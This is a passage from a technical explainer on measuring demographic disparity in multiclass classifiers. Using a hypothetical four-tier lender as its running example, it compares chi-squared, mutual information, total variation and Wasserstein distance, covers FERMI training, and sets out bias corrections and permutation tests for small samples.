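where Dₖ is the gap in class k. For the lender this is 0.25 × 0.01 × (1/0.35 + 1/0.25 + 1/0.25 + 1/0.15) ≈ 0.044. Dividing by P(k) gives rare classes more weight. With two groups the measure runs from 0 to 1.

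When disparities are small, mutual information is about half of χ², as it is here. Lowy and colleagues prove that mutual information never exceeds χ² and that the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q never exceeds √χ². For the lender, that sum is 0.20 and the bound is 0.21. A model with a low χ² therefore does well on the other measures too.

They also state that χ² is at least as large as the maximal correlation between group and prediction, but this is wrong. The maximal correlation is at least 0.20, the ordinary correlation between belonging to A and receiving one of the two lowest tiers, while χ² is only 0.044. The correct upper bound is √χ². In the proof, they treat the second-largest eigenvalue of a matrix as the maximal correlation, but it is the square of the maximal correlation.

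The main attraction of χ² is that it works with small training batches. Most of these penalties apply a curved function to averages, so the gradient from a small batch is wrong on average as well as noisy. Baharlouei and colleagues point out that this can stop ordinary gradient methods from converging. FERMI avoids the problem with an identity that holds for any number a and any positive b:

a²/b = max over w of (2wa − w²b).

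Setting a = P(g, k)/√P(g) and b = P(k), and adding up the cells, gives χ² + 1. The group shares P(g) come from the full data set and stay fixed. For a given w, the right-hand side contains only plain averages, to which each person contributes a separate term. Training repeats two steps on each batch:

1. Adjust the model to reduce the prediction error plus λ times the right-hand side, summed over the cells.
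2. Adjust the numbers w, one per group and class, to increase the right-hand side, so that it stays close to the true value of χ².

Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI converges for any batch size, even one, though only to a point where small changes no longer help. On the yes/no task in the Adult data set, FERMI did almost as well with batches of four as with the full data set. With batches of one, the competing methods did no better than randomly replacing predictions with the most common class. FERMI also did only slightly worse when the researchers hid the sex of 90% of the people.

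The three-class test of FERMI is less convincing. It used the crime data, with communities rated high, medium or low and up to 18 yes/no sensitive attributes. FERMI had the lowest error at a given level of disparity, and its lead grew with the number of attributes. But 18 attributes define 262,144 groups, and the data set has only 1,994 communities, so over 99% of the groups are empty and many of the others probably contain one community. A group with one community gets a single class 100% of the time, so its rates can match the overall rates only if nearly every community gets that class.

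### Two lenders in opposite orders

Pinsker's inequality guarantees that total variation is low when mutual information is very low, but the two measures can rank classifiers differently. The next table compares two hypothetical lenders, each with two groups of equal size.

| Tier | Lender 1: A | Lender 1: B | Lender 2: A | Lender 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
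| Small | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Premium | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

| Measure | Lender 1 | Lender 2 | Less fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class gap | 0.05 | 0.02 | Lender 1 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.02 | Lender 1 |
| Distance correlation | 0.053 | 0.021 | Lender 1 |
| Mutual information | 0.0018 | 0.0071 | Lender 2 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0036 | 0.0103 | Lender 2 |

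Lender 1 treats more people differently, since it would have to change the outcomes of 5 of every 100 applicants in A to equalize the groups' outcome rates, compared with 2 for lender 2. But lender 2 never gives anyone in B a premium loan. Total variation suits a regulator who wants to know how many people a disparity affects. Mutual information and χ² suit a regulator worried that a group is being shut out of a rare outcome, although the ratio of the two groups' rates for that outcome would show this more plainly.

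Monnier and colleagues compared MIFair with density estimation and appeared to find a similar reversal on real data, but that result depends partly on an impossible value for mutual information.

### With three classes, total variation is the largest gap

For two groups and three classes, total variation always equals the largest class gap. The gaps D₁, D₂ and D₃ add up to zero because each group's rates add up to one. At least two of the gaps have the same sign, counting zero as either sign. If these are D₁ and D₂, then D₃ = −(D₁ + D₂), so |D₃| = |D₁| + |D₂|, which makes |D₃| the largest gap. Total variation is half of |D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|, so it also equals |D₃|.

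The result also holds for more groups if both measures use the worst pair of groups. For equalized odds, it holds within each true class, but developers have to choose how to combine the values across classes.

The choice between the two measures therefore matters only from four classes on. In general,

largest gap ≤ TV ≤ ⌊K/2⌋ × largest gap,

where ⌊K/2⌋ is K/2 rounded down. The positive gaps add up to the TV, and so do the negative gaps in absolute value. One of these two sets contains at most ⌊K/2⌋ classes, none with a gap above the largest, which gives the upper limit. The four-tier lender reaches that limit, with a TV of twice its largest gap. With 28 occupations, the TV can be up to 14 times the largest gap, so a limit of 0.05 on the largest gap would still allow a TV of 0.70.

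### More classes, same disparity

If the lender divides every tier into equal subtiers, such as branches that each process the same share of every group's loans, some of the measures change even though the division affects every group in the same way.

| Measure | 4 classes | 8 classes | 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mean class gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
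| Sum of class gaps | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Chi-squared | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Distance correlation | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define demographic parity by the largest gap between groups in the rate at which any class is predicted. They note that this gap tends to shrink as the number of classes, K, grows, because the average rate across classes is 1/K. In their synthetic tests with 4, 16 and 64 classes, the measured disparity usually fell with more classes. A lower score for a 64-class model than for a four-class model therefore does not show that the 64-class model treats groups more equally.

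The mean can also hide a large gap in a single class. The gaps across K classes add up to at most 2, so their mean is at most 2/K, or 0.071 for 28 classes. If a classifier assigns one of 28 occupations to 30% of men and 10% of women and spreads the difference over the other 27, the largest gap is 0.20 but the mean is only 0.014. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues chose the maximum over the average for this reason. They compare averaging over classes to "fairness gerrymandering", in which a classifier looks fair on average while treating one intersectional group badly.

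A developer comparing models with different numbers of classes should use total variation, mutual information or χ². The largest gap is still useful for finding the class responsible for a disparity.

### More than two groups

Mutual information, χ² and distance covariance each give a single value for any number of groups. Total variation and the largest gap compare two distributions at a time, so with more than two groups an auditor must decide which pairs to compare and how to combine the results.

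Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, nine with the lender's rates for A and one with the rates for B. The largest TV between any two groups is 0.20. The average over all 45 pairs is 0.04, because 36 of the pairs have no disparity. Mutual information is 0.008 nats, the same as it would be with two groups if B made up a tenth of the population. Reporting the largest pairwise TV keeps a single group's disadvantage visible.

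Some researchers instead compare each group's rates with the overall rates. Lowy and colleagues report the largest such difference in their tests of FERMI. For the lender, it is 0.05 when the groups are equally large and 0.09 when B makes up a tenth of the applicants. The gap between A and B is 0.10 in both cases, but the overall rate is closer to the rate of the larger group.

The maximum of χ² also depends on the number of groups. It is one less than the number of classes or the number of groups, whichever is smaller. With four classes and five groups, χ² can reach 3, so an auditor should divide χ² by its maximum before comparing it with a two-group result.

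In synthetic tests, Putzel and Lee found lower accuracy after adjusting classifiers for parity across three groups than across two, and they expect the loss to grow with the number of groups.

### Ordered classes

Of these measures, only distance covariance with numbered tiers depends on how far apart two tiers are. The TV is 0.20 in every row of the next table, but the size of the disadvantage differs. The gaps are A's rate minus B's for the refused, small, standard and premium tiers.

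| Gaps | TV | Average number of tiers between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0, +0.20, −0.20, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| +0.10, −0.10, +0.10, −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| +0.10, +0.10, −0.10, −0.10 (the lender) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| +0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The last column is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups. When classes lie on a line, it takes three steps to compute:

1. For each tier except the highest, find the share of each group at or below it.
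2. Take the absolute difference between the two groups' shares.
3. Multiply each difference by the distance to the next tier and add up the results.

For the lender, the differences are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.40. Dividing this sum by the TV gives 2, so making the groups match would require the applicants who change tiers to move two tiers on average.

The distances between tiers need not be equal. If the tiers were worth $0, $5,000, $20,000 and $50,000, the result would be 0.10 × 5,000 + 0.20 × 15,000 + 0.10 × 30,000 = $6,500. A dollar figure is easy to explain to a court or a customer, but it depends on choosing the right values, and a refusal may harm someone by more than the $5,000 they did not receive.

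For equalized odds, an auditor can do the same calculation within each true class. This would suit Putzel and Lee's example of predicting when someone will reoffend, where larger errors are worse. The distance between outcomes does not matter if the groups' confusion matrices match exactly, but it does matter when judging how serious a violation is.

### Disparities produced by chance

So far the rates have been exact, but in practice an auditor estimates them from a sample. Because of sampling error, even a perfectly fair classifier will show some disparity. Gaps above and below zero do not cancel, because all the measures use absolute values, squares or something similar.

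Suppose a fair classifier uses K equally likely classes and the sample contains n people from each of two groups. The gap in each class then has a standard error of √(2(1/K)(1 − 1/K)/n). The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is about 0.80 times its standard error. Adding up the classes and halving gives

average TV ≈ √( (K − 1) / 3.14n ).

The next table gives average results for samples of 100 people per group.

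| Measure | 2 classes | 4 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class gap | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Total variation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Mutual information | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0225 |
| Chi-squared | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Distance correlation | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The ten-class values for mutual information and χ² are about the same as the true values for the four-tier lender. On a sample of this size, a fair ten-class classifier can therefore look as unfair by these two measures as a lender who disadvantages 20 of every 100 applicants in one group.

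The ten-class TV falls to 0.05 with 1,000 people per group and to 0.02 with 10,000. Unequal groups need more people in total to reach the same TV. With four classes and 1,000 people in total, the average TV is 0.04 when the groups are equal and 0.07 when they are split 900 to 100. The formula of Laakom and colleagues, which adds 2 to each group's size, can increase the false disparity further when group sizes differ.

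Alabdulmohsin and colleagues state that the largest gap of a fair classifier grows in proportion to √(ln K) because more classes mean more chances of an extreme value. This is true if every class has the same standard error, but the standard error shrinks as classes become rarer, so the largest gap in the table stops growing. With 100 classes, the largest gap would be about 0.04. They also warn that some classes will be rare in a sample even if all are equally likely. If 1,000 people fall at random into 100 classes, each class gets ten people on average, and two classes typically differ by three or four.

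Equalized odds needs much more data because the auditor has to estimate the rates separately for each true class. With two groups and N people in total, chance adds about K(K − 1)/(2N) to the estimate of conditional mutual information. For four tiers and 1,000 applicants that is 0.006 nats, slightly more than the true value of 0.0055 nats in the earlier example, where only one true class had a disparity.

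*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) measures gender gaps in models that predict occupations, trained on samples of different sizes. With 10,000 examples, only 41 people in the test set were predicted to be surgeons, compared with 903 with 120,000 examples. The models usually identified female surgeons correctly less often than male surgeons, but on some of the small samples the gap reversed. The paper recommends comparing how often the model predicts each occupation for men and women, because that gap was more stable. The drawback is that this comparison checks demographic parity instead of equalized odds.

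*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) reports that when groups differ in size, sample size alone can shift the metrics behind disparate impact, equalized odds and predictive parity, which may hide or exaggerate a disparity.

### Correcting the estimates

Subtracting the average for a fair classifier from the measured total variation (TV) overcorrects. With 100 people per group, a fair four-class classifier has an average measured TV of about 0.10, but the four-tier lender, whose true TV is 0.20, has an average measured TV of only 0.205. Subtracting 0.10 would therefore roughly halve the lender's real disparity. The lender's average is close to its true value because chance errors rarely change the sign of a large gap, so they mostly cancel.

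Mutual information is easier to correct. With R groups, chance adds about

(K − 1)(R − 1) / 2N

whether or not the classifier is fair, as long as every combination of group and class has a reasonable number of people. An auditor can simply subtract this amount. For χ², twice the amount is right for a fair classifier and approximately right for small disparities.

An auditor can also correct squared gaps by subtracting an estimate of the squared standard error for each class, because the average of a squared estimate is the squared true value plus the squared standard error. Shi and colleagues' estimator of distance covariance already removes the bias. Huang and Liu use the simple estimator, which is never negative and so is too high on average for a fair classifier. They prove that it approaches the true value as the batch grows and suggest using this result to choose a batch size. With batches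 of 256, two equal groups and the lender's overall tier rates, the simple estimator would average about 0.0014 for a fair lender, compared with a true value of 0.005 for the lender in the example.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studies the same problem for many groups and one rate, such as accuracy or the approval rate. Lum, Zhang and Bower simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups and tested six ways of summarizing the differences between groups, including the largest difference and the average deviation. All six gave results that were too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. For example, if 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 0.80, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically differ by about 0.28.

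This can mislead a developer who compares attributes. A model may look less fair by language than by age only because the data set has 40 languages and 15 age groups. Excluding the small groups reduces the bias, but Lum and colleagues object that this leaves out people who may already be marginalized.

To correct for this, they compute the variance of the rates between groups and subtract the average squared standard error. If the result is negative, they report zero.

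A confidence interval needs a second correction. The usual bootstrap method draws many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and looks at how much the result varies. But the observed rates already contain chance errors, and each redrawn sample adds more. For a group of n people with a true rate of μ, the variance of the redrawn rate is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

almost twice that of the original estimate. Lum and colleagues subtract this larger amount from each redrawn result. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time actually did so, in 1,000 simulations with 100 groups.

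| Simulation | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Without any correction, the intervals never included zero when the groups' true rates were the same, so an auditor would have found a disparity every time. Bootstrapping total variation (TV) has the same flaw. For the fair ten-class classifier with 100 people per group, the measured TV averages 0.17, and the TV of the bootstrap resamples averages about 0.24.

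Lum and colleagues also trained a yes/no income classifier on Adult and compared 8 age groups and 5 racial groups. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The ordinary intervals for differences in true positive rates excluded zero for both attributes, while the corrected ones included it. With so few people in some groups, the data were consistent with both equal rates and fairly large differences.

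For total variation itself, an auditor can use its link to guessing a person's group. Shen and colleagues state the link for groups of any size by averaging the correct rates for the two groups. A guessing rule looks too good on the data used to choose it, so the auditor should split the sample:

1. In one half, find the classes that A receives more often than B.
2. In the other half, measure the gap between A and B for those classes combined.

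For a fair classifier, the estimate of TV averages zero. When there is a disparity, the average can be too low but never too high, because the classes chosen using the first half of the data may be the wrong ones. The estimate therefore suits an auditor who wants to avoid false accusations better than one who wants to certify a model as fair. Averaging over several different splits makes it more stable.

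### Permutation tests

An auditor who only wants to know whether chance could explain a disparity can use a permutation test. It works for any of the measures and needs no formula for the bias:

1. Compute the measure from the actual data.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random among the people, leaving their predictions unchanged, and compute the measure again.
3. Repeat the second step at least 1,000 times.
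4. Count the shuffled results that are at least as large as the actual one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. This is the p-value.

Shuffling the group labels removes any systematic link between group and prediction but keeps the group sizes and overall class rates. The shuffled results show how much disparity chance alone produces in this data set, given its rare classes and small groups. For equalized odds, the auditor shuffles group labels only among people with the same true class.

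With 100 applicants in each group and exactly the lender's rates, a test that uses χ² gives a p-value of about 0.03. With 50 in each group, the same rates give about 0.22. The auditor can also test the largest gap, which accounts for having searched all the classes for the worst one. Testing each class separately and reporting the smallest p-value doesn't account for that search.

The people in the test must not come from the model's training data, because training may have fitted the predictions to their actual groups. Shuffled group labels would then not be a fair comparison.

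A permutation test does not measure the size of a disparity. With a million records, even a gap of 0.003 in a common class will usually give a tiny p-value, while with 50 people per group, a gap of 0.10 may be indistinguishable from chance. An auditor who must show that a gap is below some limit needs a confidence interval for the gap.
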